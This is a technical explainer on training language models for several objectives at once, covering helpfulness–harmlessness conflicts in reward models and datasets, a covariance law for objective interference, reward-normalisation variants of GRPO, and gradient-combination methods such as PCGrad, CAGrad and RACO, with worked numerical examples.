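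Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons is a cleaner measure of the loss in performance from training on both objectives. The smallest SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, scored 70.3 per cent when trained and tested on helpfulness alone, 70.6 on harmlessness alone and 64.4 on both. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 74.5, 73.8 and 73.2. The loss shrank from about 6 points in the smaller model to about 1 in the larger, consistent with what Bai and colleagues found, although GPT-2 did not improve as steadily with size.

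### Neurons used by both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. A neuron is a unit in one of the model's layers that outputs a single number, its activation. For each reward model, they averaged every neuron's activation over data for that model's objective and selected the 10 per cent with the highest averages. Zeroing these neurons had more effect than zeroing neurons selected at random or by how much their activations had changed during training.

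Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points. But each kind of model improved somewhat on the other objective's tasks. The researchers infer that these neurons promote their own objective and suppress the opposing one.

The 12-point average combines large changes in opposite directions. The harmlessness models lost 22 to 30 points on the six tasks that mainly reward refusing, but gained about 25 on the two where answering is right. On XSTest, their accuracy fell from 99 to 71 per cent on prompts they should refuse and rose from 6 to 33 per cent on prompts they should answer. Both figures moved towards 50, as they would if zeroing the neurons just weakened a general preference for refusals. The scores also clustered closer to zero, which fits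 this explanation.

The neurons selected for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50 per cent, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets drawn in the same proportions from each layer overlapped by 30 per cent. In the mixed model, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

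Shared neurons might not cause conflict if both objectives used them in the same way. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the single-objective helpfulness model into the mixed model and recorded whether the mixed model's accuracy rose or fell. They then repeated this with the harmlessness model. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

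On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50 and random neurons averaged +0.375, which is the paper's best evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to show much.

The way the researchers chose neurons leaves some doubt about the overlap. Some neurons are probably very active on almost any text, so they would appear on both lists whatever the objective. The random comparison controls for the neurons' layers, but not for how active they generally are. The models are also small, and zeroing neurons barely affected GPT-2 Large.

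Two objectives can use the same neurons without sharing a direction. For example, the activation patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two neurons but are orthogonal. A subspace method could in principle separate these patterns, but a method that assigns whole neurons to objectives could not.

### Separate labels on the same answers

Developers can avoid putting both objectives into one reward model by collecting separate labels for each. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this for Alpaca-7B's answers to nearly 17,000 red-teaming prompts. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking placed every safe answer above every unsafe one. Accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would therefore rank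 high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a later dataset of the same kind that expands the list to 19 categories of harm and adds three levels of severity. Its 166,800 comparisons include separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as single labels that combine the two.

With separate labels, one network can learn to score helpfulness and another to score harm, so neither has to reward compliance on some prompts and refusal on others. In the BeaverTails experiments, the helpfulness score had no significant correlation with whether an answer was safe.

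Annotators also seem to find it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues found that their annotators agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 per cent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 per cent when they had to give one overall preference. To give an overall preference, annotators must weigh safety against helpfulness, and they may do so differently.

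A single preference can also leave out most of what a rater thinks about safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two medical answers and rated each one for safety. By the same clinician's rating, the chosen answer was less safe than the other in 4.0 per cent of 5,162 votes and no safer in 46.0 per cent. The preferences rarely contradicted the safety ratings, but a reward model trained on the preferences would learn little about safety from nearly half the votes.

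Models trained on separate labels do better, but part of the gain may come from the training algorithm. Training an instruction-tuned Llama 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF's separate labels produced a model that beat the original 87.8 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 92.5 per cent on harmlessness. Training on the dataset's single labels gave 82.5 and 86.8 per cent. The first model used Safe RLHF, which limits average harm, while the second used ordinary reinforcement learning. The BeaverTails comparison on Alpaca-7B found a larger gain, but it also used different algorithms for the two kinds of label.

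### How often the labels conflict

Li and colleagues found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in BeaverTails favour opposite answers in more than half of pairs. Two unrelated labels would differ half the time, so on these prompts the more helpful answer tends to be the more harmful one. Random mistakes by annotators can't explain this, because they would only push the rate towards 50 per cent. But BeaverTails consists of provocative prompts answered by a weak model, so it is weak evidence about everyday requests. In HelpSteer, where the ratings cover general qualities such as correctness and verbosity, more than 10 per cent of pairs had conflicts, and the share rose as Li and colleagues included more qualities.

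More recent measurements also vary with the task. Lee and colleagues had pairs of reward models score answers from a model that had not yet been trained on either objective. In dialogue, the paired models systematically disagreed about which answer was better. On summaries, they agreed about half the time, so their rankings were almost unrelated and improving one objective need not worsen the other.

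Datasets with only one label per pair can also conflict with each other. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds little active preference for less harmful answers in general arena data, where people vote between answers from different chatbots. Adding many such votes to a safety dataset would probably dilute the safety signal, even if no pair had contradictory labels.

One response is to discard conflicting pairs. *VC-Soup* (2026) proposes filtering data by how consistently a pair improves every objective. This gets harder with more objectives. If 15 scores were unrelated, one answer would beat the other on all of them in about 1 pair in 16,000. *STAGE* tried strict filtering with 15 objectives. It sampled 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts and got fewer than 2,000 training examples.

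Filtering can also remove useful examples. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) presents two answers to a request for help with a phishing website. Both refuse, but one also offers legitimate guidance. That answer scores 16.87 points higher for helpfulness and 6.19 points lower for harmlessness, so the pair counts as a conflict. A strict filter would discard the pair, even though the answer with guidance is a good example of how to refuse helpfully.

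### Why the conflict returns

Separate reward models keep the two judgements apart, but the conflict returns when developers combine the scores to train the language model. In another pair from the same paper, a user asks for a senator's home address. Giving an address scores 10.09 points higher on helpfulness than refusing, but 45.38 points lower on harmlessness.

If a developer uses a weighted sum, the bare refusal scores highest on the phishing request when helpfulness has a weight below about 0.27, and giving out the address scores highest on the other request when the weight is above about 0.82. The better answer scores highest in both cases at any weight in between, but there may be no weight that works for every prompt in a larger set. Separate reward models at least let the developer change the weight without collecting new labels.

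## How raising a combined score can lower one of its parts

Once a developer has chosen the weights, training raises the combined score, but not necessarily every reward in it. Lu and Jiang worked out when a small training step lowers one of the rewards, then tested nine ways of combining objectives to see how often this happens.

### The covariance law

Suppose a model gives response y to a prompt with probability p(y), and s(y) is the combined score of that response. Lu and Jiang analyse an idealised training step that chooses new probabilities q to maximise

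average of s(y) under q − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p)

where η is the step size. A small η keeps q close to p. DPO starts from a problem of the same form, and the solution also has the same form: the new probability of each response is proportional to p(y) · exp(η s(y)).

When η is small, exp(η s) is about 1 + η s. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

new p(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

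where s̄ is the average score before the step. Responses with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely. To see what happens to one objective, multiply both sides by its reward r(y) and add up over all responses:

change in average r ≈ η · [average of r·s − (average of r) × (average of s)] = η · Cov(r, s)

This is the local covariance law. The covariance Cov(r, s) is positive if responses that score well overall also tend to do well on this objective, and negative if they tend to do badly on it. With many prompts, the change depends on the average covariance across them. The law holds for any way of computing s. It also guarantees that the combined score does not fall, to first order, because the covariance of s with itself is its variance, which is never negative, whereas an individual objective's covariance with s can be.

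For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ · Var(r₁) + w₂ · Cov(r₁, r₂)

The first part is never negative, so the first objective falls only if the model's responses that do well on one objective tend to do badly on the other, and the second part is large enough to outweigh the first. This is more likely when the second objective has a large weight or its reward varies a lot between responses.

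### An accurate answer and a short one

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that has only two possible responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one response is accurate but long, and gets a reward of 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness. The other is wrong but short, and gets 0 for accuracy and 1 for conciseness. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and conciseness 0.6, so the accurate response has a combined score of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Both start with a probability of 0.5.

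Average accuracy is 0.5, the average score is 0.5, and the average of their product is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the covariance is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. With a step size of 1, the law predicts that expected accuracy will fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and the exact formula gives the same result to two decimal places. After ten steps, accuracy is about 0.12, although the combined score has risen from 0.50 to 0.58.

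Accuracy falls at every step when the model has only these two responses, but with a third it can rise first and then fall. Suppose the third is a long, wrong answer that scores 0, and the model starts by giving it 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The average score is 0.10. The accurate response scores well above that, so it becomes more likely, and its covariance with the score is positive (0.03). But as the long, wrong answer becomes rarer, the average score rises above the accurate response's score of 0.4. Accuracy rises from 0.10 to about 0.21 in the first five steps, then falls to 0.12 after ten and 0.02 after twenty.

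The rewards and weights stay the same. The sign flips because the covariance depends on how often the model gives each response, and training changes that. In both examples, giving accuracy more than half the weight would keep accuracy from falling.

### Nine ways of combining objectives

Lu and Jiang tested five methods that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. The reward methods were:

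- an equally weighted sum
- a sum whose weights change during training
- a Lagrangian method, which sets minimum levels for some objectives, much as Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm
- smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which adds weight to objectives that are far below their best result so far
- PAMA, which failed to learn in most of the maths tests

The gradient methods were MGDA, from research on optimising several objectives at once, and GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, from research on training one network for several tasks.

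The main experiment used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each response earned 0 or 1 on each of three objectives. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required an answer in a box and signs of step-by-step working, such as a numbered list. Conciseness required the response to be shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

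Lu and Jiang counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than the usual noise and by more than 15 per cent of its range, while another objective improved after that peak. The objective that fell could still end above its starting value. They tested ten methods, including their own, COVER, in 30 runs. Interference occurred in 19 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the objective that fell was always accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equally weighted sum caused interference.

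Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
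| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Joint training more than doubled the fall in accuracy, so most of the fall came from the other objectives. The conciseness reward is the most likely cause. It favors responses that are shorter than average, and the average falls as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them never stops. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be unavoidable when hard problems have to be solved in about 110 tokens. The study doesn't separate that loss from the loss caused by interference that a better method could prevent.

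The difference between models persisted at larger sizes. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51, and two other models, each with 8 billion parameters, ended well below their starting accuracy. Qwen3-8B-Base, however, improved on all three objectives. Its responses also became shorter, but they still averaged about 650 tokens, compared with about 100 for the others.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

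The study's only safety test, on PKU-SafeRLHF, provides almost no evidence about whether helpfulness and harmlessness interfere. It found no interference, as harmlessness was 0.999 before and after training while helpfulness rose from 0.390 to 0.717. But the harmlessness score came from a classifier that detects toxic language. A polite answer to a dangerous request would pass, so the score was nearly perfect from the start. The helpfulness score only counted words, up to 120.

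### Falls that the law does not predict

These falls occurred without strong gradient conflict. Lu and Jiang measured the cosine similarity (the inner product divided by the product of the lengths) between each pair of objectives' gradients. On all three models it was mostly zero or positive, and it moved towards zero during training. A method that acts only when an inner product is negative would have had little to correct.

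The covariance law did no better at predicting the fall in accuracy on MATH-500. Accuracy covaried negatively with the score on fewer than 1 per cent of training prompts, yet it fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 under the equally weighted sum. Coverage on XSum collapsed, although its covariance with the score was negative on only about 2 per cent of prompts.

The law came closest on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where "helpfulness" was again a word count. Helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42 per cent of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value. But the average covariance was just above zero, so strictly the law predicted a small rise.

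Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law covering only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a series of steps that each raised accuracy would also raise it overall. The mismatches seem more likely to arise because the law assumes that training can change the probability of each response separately, whereas real updates change weights shared by all prompts and responses. Rewarding short answers to easy problems may therefore also shorten the answers to hard ones. Lu and Jiang also measured covariance on training prompts but accuracy on test prompts, which may explain some of the mismatches.

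To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang turn to a condition on the whole course of training, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½ ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

Here V is the average combined score and V* is the best possible one. If μ is positive, the gradient can approach zero only when V is close to V*, so training cannot get stuck at a much lower score. In their formula, μ is larger when the model already assigns a high probability to the best response, when that response has a high score, and when the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce each other. Models can differ in all these respects, so the same procedure might succeed on one and stall on another at a point that favours the easier objectives.

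This analysis only suggests why Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5. Lu and Jiang did not calculate μ for either model, because doing so takes too much computation. The guarantee also seems unlikely to apply to long responses. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, which makes μ negative. Even if μ were positive, the guarantee would cover only the combined score, not its individual parts.

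### Raising the weight of a neglected objective

Lu and Jiang built COVER on the covariance law. After each update, it calculates the covariance between each objective's reward and the push that the update gave to each response, which is positive if the update made the response more likely. It keeps a running average c̄ of this covariance and compares it with a target c*. If c̄ is below the target, COVER raises the objective's weight w:

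log w ← log w + 0.05 · (c* − c̄)

For example, with a target of 0.40 and a running average of 0.10, the weight grows by about 1.5 per cent per step. If c̄ has reached the target, the weight stays the same. COVER never lowers a weight, but an objective's share of the total falls when the other weights rise. The method needs no separate gradient for each objective, so it adds very little computation.

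When COVER was tested on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the best target for accuracy was 0.40. With this target, final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 under the equally weighted sum, and accuracy fell 0.101 from its peak instead of 0.149. But conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859, and responses grew from 116 to 189 tokens. COVER therefore changed the trade-off between objectives without improving all of them.

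Most of the gain may come from giving accuracy more weight. The running average for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. It never reached the target of 0.40, so COVER raised the weight at every step, until accuracy had 74 per cent of the total. With a target of 0.15, which is within the usual range, final accuracy was 0.351, no better than with the equally weighted sum. Training with the weights fixed at COVER's averages would separate the effect of adjusting the weights from the effect of larger weights. Lu and Jiang report this comparison for IFEval, where COVER followed instructions better than the fixed weights did (0.714 against 0.676) but scored lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

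COVER also reacts too slowly to a sudden collapse. On XSum, coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, by which time COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33 to 35 per cent. Coverage ended at 0.053, about the same as without COVER, and faithfulness to the reference summary was lower. On PKU-SafeRLHF, COVER kept raising the weight on harmlessness, from 0.33 to 2.25, even though harmlessness was already almost perfect. When every response gets nearly the same reward, the covariance is close to zero, and COVER can't distinguish this case from a neglected objective.

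### Adding rewards before normalising them

Some interference comes from the order in which an algorithm adds and rescales the rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. With several objectives, developers usually add the rewards and then normalise the total, so the reward that varies most within the group has the most influence on the advantage.

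*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. If two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added together, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of this imbalance when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into accurate and readable Japanese. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English. With separate normalisation, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66.

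Changing the reward to penalise answers in the wrong language also solved most of the problem. In translation into Chinese, 69 per cent of the GRPO model's answers were in the wrong language without the penalty, compared with 6 per cent for the model trained with separate normalisation. With the penalty, both figures fell to about 1 per cent.

Adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the responses have totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response meets both objectives instead of one. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the batch of prompts. Before the rescaling, the advantages are ±0.71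 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

Normalising each reward separately can also distinguish between responses with the same total. In this invented group of four responses, one earns the first reward and two earn the second.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
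| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Response A gets a larger advantage than B and C because it does something rarer. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that when GRPO adds the rewards first, two responses with the same weighted total always get the same advantage.

Within any one group, though, separate normalisation still amounts to a weighted sum, with each weight divided by that reward's standard deviation. The rewards can therefore still cancel out when responses earn different combinations of them. Liu and colleagues say that their method gives non-zero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. With equal weights, however, all three advantages are zero, because each response's second reward is one minus its first.

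GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the experiments. In one, researchers used each method to train DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the original model was right 29.8 per cent of the time, but 91.5 per cent of its answers went over the limit. GRPO reduced the overruns to 10.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent. GDPO reduced them to 6.5 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4 per cent.

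Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model's answers went over the limit. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, and the model learned to do it first. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct. This raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but it also increased overruns from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The rule works like Yuan and colleagues' product of helpfulness and safety.

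A later comparison found a smaller benefit from GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on seven rewards for writing code. Average test scores for GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, scored highest at every size. Like GRPO, it adds the rewards first, but it divides by a number based on the correlations between them. Responses with the same total still get the same advantage, and only the relative influence of different prompts changes. If that change was enough to beat GDPO, then failing to distinguish between responses with the same total was probably not what limited GRPO on these tasks.

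### Trade-offs that no weights select

A weighted sum can also miss some compromises between objectives whatever the weights, and normalising within each group doesn't reliably fix this. In the earlier example of models scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), no weights selected the third. On a graph with one objective on each axis, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards until it touches the last available point.

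*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses this picture to explain why fixed weights miss any part of the Pareto front that curves inwards. Whatever the weights, a point elsewhere on the front has a higher weighted sum. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that if the whole front curves inwards, only its two ends can have the highest sum.

Suppose responses range from y = 0, which serves only the first objective, to y = 1, which serves only the second, and the two rewards are (1 − y)² and y². The response at y = 0.5 earns 0.25 on each objective. No other response raises one reward without lowering the other, but for any choice of weights, at least one of y = 0 and y = 1 has a higher weighted sum.

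The limit is weaker for a model's average rewards. A model that gave the response at each end half the time would average 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than always giving the halfway response. If training could set the probability of every response freely, such mixtures would fill in any inward curve. But training can only adjust the model's weights, and some mixtures may be impossible to produce that way.

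A developer may also want more than good average scores. A model that answered the fireworks request with the full calculation half the time and flatly refused it the other half could have reasonable averages for helpfulness and harmlessness, but every answer would fail on one of the two objectives.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, describe the opposite problem, where a weighted sum produces only compromises. They change the rewards to 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². With equal weights, the model with the highest combined score always gives the halfway response, y = 0.5, which earns 0.75 on each objective. That is a poor result if users can sample several responses and keep the one they like best. If a model gave y = 0 half the time and y = 1 the other half, 94 per cent of sets of four samples would include the user's preferred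 response, so the response the user keeps would earn 0.94 on average.

Some other ways of combining objectives can select a compromise on an inward curve. Tchebycheff scalarisation, in its basic form, minimises the largest shortfall from the best value of each objective. Among the three models above, it selects the one at (0.4, 0.4), because that model's largest shortfall is 0.6, while each of the others falls short by 1 on one objective.

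Training may still fail to reach a compromise that a method can select in principle. In Lu and Jiang's IFEval test, the smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation collapsed to one-token responses, which scored 1 for conciseness and 0 for helpfulness. Changing the weights during training, as the dynamic weighting paper proposes, made almost no difference on MATH-500, where the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for the fixed sum.

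## Finding one update for conflicting gradients

A developer can compute a separate gradient for each objective, rather than combining the objectives into one score, and look for a single step that improves them all. The main rules for finding this step, PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad, date from 2012 to 2021, and researchers tested them mostly on image recognition and simulated robots. RACO, GAPO and MGDA-Decoupled later adapted them to language models.

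### Two gradients that conflict

Suppose a model has two weights and two objectives, with loss gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4). Their average is g₀ = (−1, 2), which g₂ dominates because it is five times as long as g₁. The inner product of g₀ is −1 with g₁ and 11 with g₂, so a step of −0.1 · g₀ raises the first loss by about 0.1 and lowers the second by about 1.1.

PCGrad, the "gradient surgery" of Yu and colleagues, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

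- g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.12 · (−3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48)
- g₂ becomes (−3, 4) + 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 4)

The multipliers are −g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖² and −g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖². The two results sum to (0.64, 4.48), which has positive inner products with both original gradients (0.64 and 16), so both losses fall. If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them unchanged. With three or more objectives, it projects each gradient against the others in random order, and a later projection can restore a conflict that an earlier one removed. Projecting only g₂ would give the first objective priority, which is how some methods protect general abilities from safety training.

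Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad for cases where gradients conflict, their sizes are very unequal, and curvature is high. An ordinary step then improves the dominant objective less than expected from its gradient, and worsens the other more than expected. They prove that if all three conditions are strong enough and the step is large enough, one PCGrad step gives a combined loss no higher than an ordinary step would.

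MGDA (the multiple gradient descent algorithm) instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to deep networks. In the example, the possible averages form the line segment from (1, 0) to (−3, 4). The point on it closest to zero is (0.5, 0.5), which puts a weight of 0.875 on g₁ and 0.125 on g₂. This vector is at right angles to the segment, so it has the same inner product, 0.5, with both gradients. A small step therefore lowers both losses by the same amount.

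Equal progress becomes a problem when one objective has nearly converged. If g₁ shrank to (0.1, 0), the shortest average would be about (0.06, 0.05), and its inner product with each gradient would be only 0.006. The second objective would almost stop improving, although its gradient had not changed.

### Staying close to the average

CAGrad, short for conflict-averse gradient descent, limits how far the update can move from the average gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, define the update d as the solution to

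maximise the smaller of g₁·d and g₂·d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

CAGrad limits how far the update can be from the average gradient, and within that limit it picks the update that maximizes the smallest improvement across objectives. The parameter c sets the limit. When c is 0, the update is the average gradient. When c is very large, the update points in the same direction as MGDA's.

Searching over billions of weights would be impractical, but the solution always has the form

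d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G/‖G‖, where G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂

The remaining unknowns are the correction weights p₁ and p₂, which are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise G·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖. In the example, any c between 0 and 1 gives p = (1, 0), so the correction points along g₁ and the update is (−1 + 2.24c, 2).

The table compares the rules for a step of size 0.1. PCGrad's update is halved to put it on the same scale as the average.

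| Rule | Update | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (−1, 2) | +0.10 | −1.10 |
| PCGrad | (0.32, 2.24) | −0.03 | −0.80 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (−0.11, 2) | +0.01 | −0.83 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.12, 2) | −0.01 | −0.76 |

With c = 0.4, CAGrad still makes the first objective slightly worse, because no update within that distance improves both. All these figures are first-order predictions. Most training also uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight separately, so the actual step can point in a somewhat different direction.

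### When no step improves everything

Now suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−3, 0). Any small step that lowers one loss raises the other. Such a model is *Pareto-critical*, meaning no direction improves every objective. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, here 0.75g₁ + 0.25g₂. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-critical, but the reverse isn't always true, because a better model may exist that small improving steps can't reach.

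In this example, MGDA and PCGrad both produce an update of zero, so training stops. The Pareto-critical point they reach depends on where training began. CAGrad with c = 0.4 continues with an update of (−0.6, 0), which lowers the second loss but raises the first. For any c below 1, CAGrad stops only where the average gradient is zero. None of the three methods can remove the conflict, and they differ in which compromise between the objectives they reach.

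When two objectives both have non-zero gradients, some update improves both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Exact opposition is unlikely in a model with billions of weights, so such an update nearly always exists. But it may be tiny, and it is only guaranteed to help on the batch of examples used to compute the gradients.

Conflict may also have been easier to avoid in the fields these methods came from. A vision network usually has a separate output for each task, so one network can often do well on all of them. But helpfulness and harmlessness are both judged on the same answer.

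### How RACO works

RACO is the method that Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026. It applies CAGrad to DPO losses, one for each objective. The user chooses a weight wᵢ for each objective and a value of c below 1. For two objectives, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
2. Compute each objective's DPO loss on the batch, and its gradient gᵢ.
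3. Form the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.
4. Find the correction weights p₁ and p₂ by CAGrad's rule, using this g₀ in place of the plain average. With two objectives, a formula gives the answer.
5. Clip each correction weight to the user's weight: p̃ᵢ = min(pᵢ, wᵢ).
6. Form the clipped correction G̃ = p̃₁g₁ + p̃₂g₂.
7. Set the update to g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G̃/‖G̃‖, or to g₀ alone if G̃ is zero.
8. Subtract the update, multiplied by the step size, from the model's weights.

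Clipping is the new part, and without it CAGrad can over-correct towards an objective that the user weighted lightly. Such an objective has little influence on g₀, so it is often the one that g₀ improves least. CAGrad maximises the smallest improvement across objectives, so it may direct most of the correction towards that objective.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts on which the objectives prefer opposite answers. The user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95, the gradients are (1, −1.76) and (−1, 0.24), and g₀ is (−0.90, 0.14). CAGrad sets the correction weights to 0.69 and 0.31, which gives the first objective far more influence on the correction than the user's weight of 0.05 would. The correction then points partly against g₀, with a cosine similarity of −0.46. Clipping reduces the first correction weight to 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged, which raises the similarity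 to 0.98.

| | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted gradient, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad improves both losses in the first step. RACO raises the lightly weighted loss even more than the plain weighted gradient does, because its correction points in almost the same direction as g₀ and so acts much like a larger step size. After 100 steps, RACO falls between CAGrad and the plain weighted gradient on every measure. Clipping therefore follows the user's weights more closely but protects the lightly weighted objective somewhat less.

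Clipping has no effect when the whole correction falls on one objective. With gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 4) and equal weights, clipping reduces p from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). This shortens the correction without changing its direction, and dividing by ‖G̃‖ in line 7 restores its length.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges if the gradients don't change too abruptly and the step size η is small enough. After T steps,

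smallest ‖g₀‖² so far ≤ 2L/(η(1 − c²)T)

where L is the weighted loss at the start. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the weighted gradient must become very small. If training settles at a point, that point is Pareto-critical and the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero there.

Plain gradient descent on the weighted loss is the case c = 0, so it has the same guarantee, with the tightest bound. At c = 0.8 the bound is 2.8 times as large. The theorem therefore shows that the correction does not prevent convergence, but not that it leads to a better compromise. A second theorem compares RACO with CAGrad, but not with the plain weighted gradient. It shows that, with two objectives, clipping never reduces the guaranteed fall in weighted loss per step.

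The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### RACO on summaries

For the summarisation test, Chen and colleagues used about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The two objectives conflicted in 60 per cent of pairs, where the annotators had chosen the longer summary. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RACO, with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses, and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weights of the losses during training.

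When the weights were unequal, the other two methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models across five weight settings.

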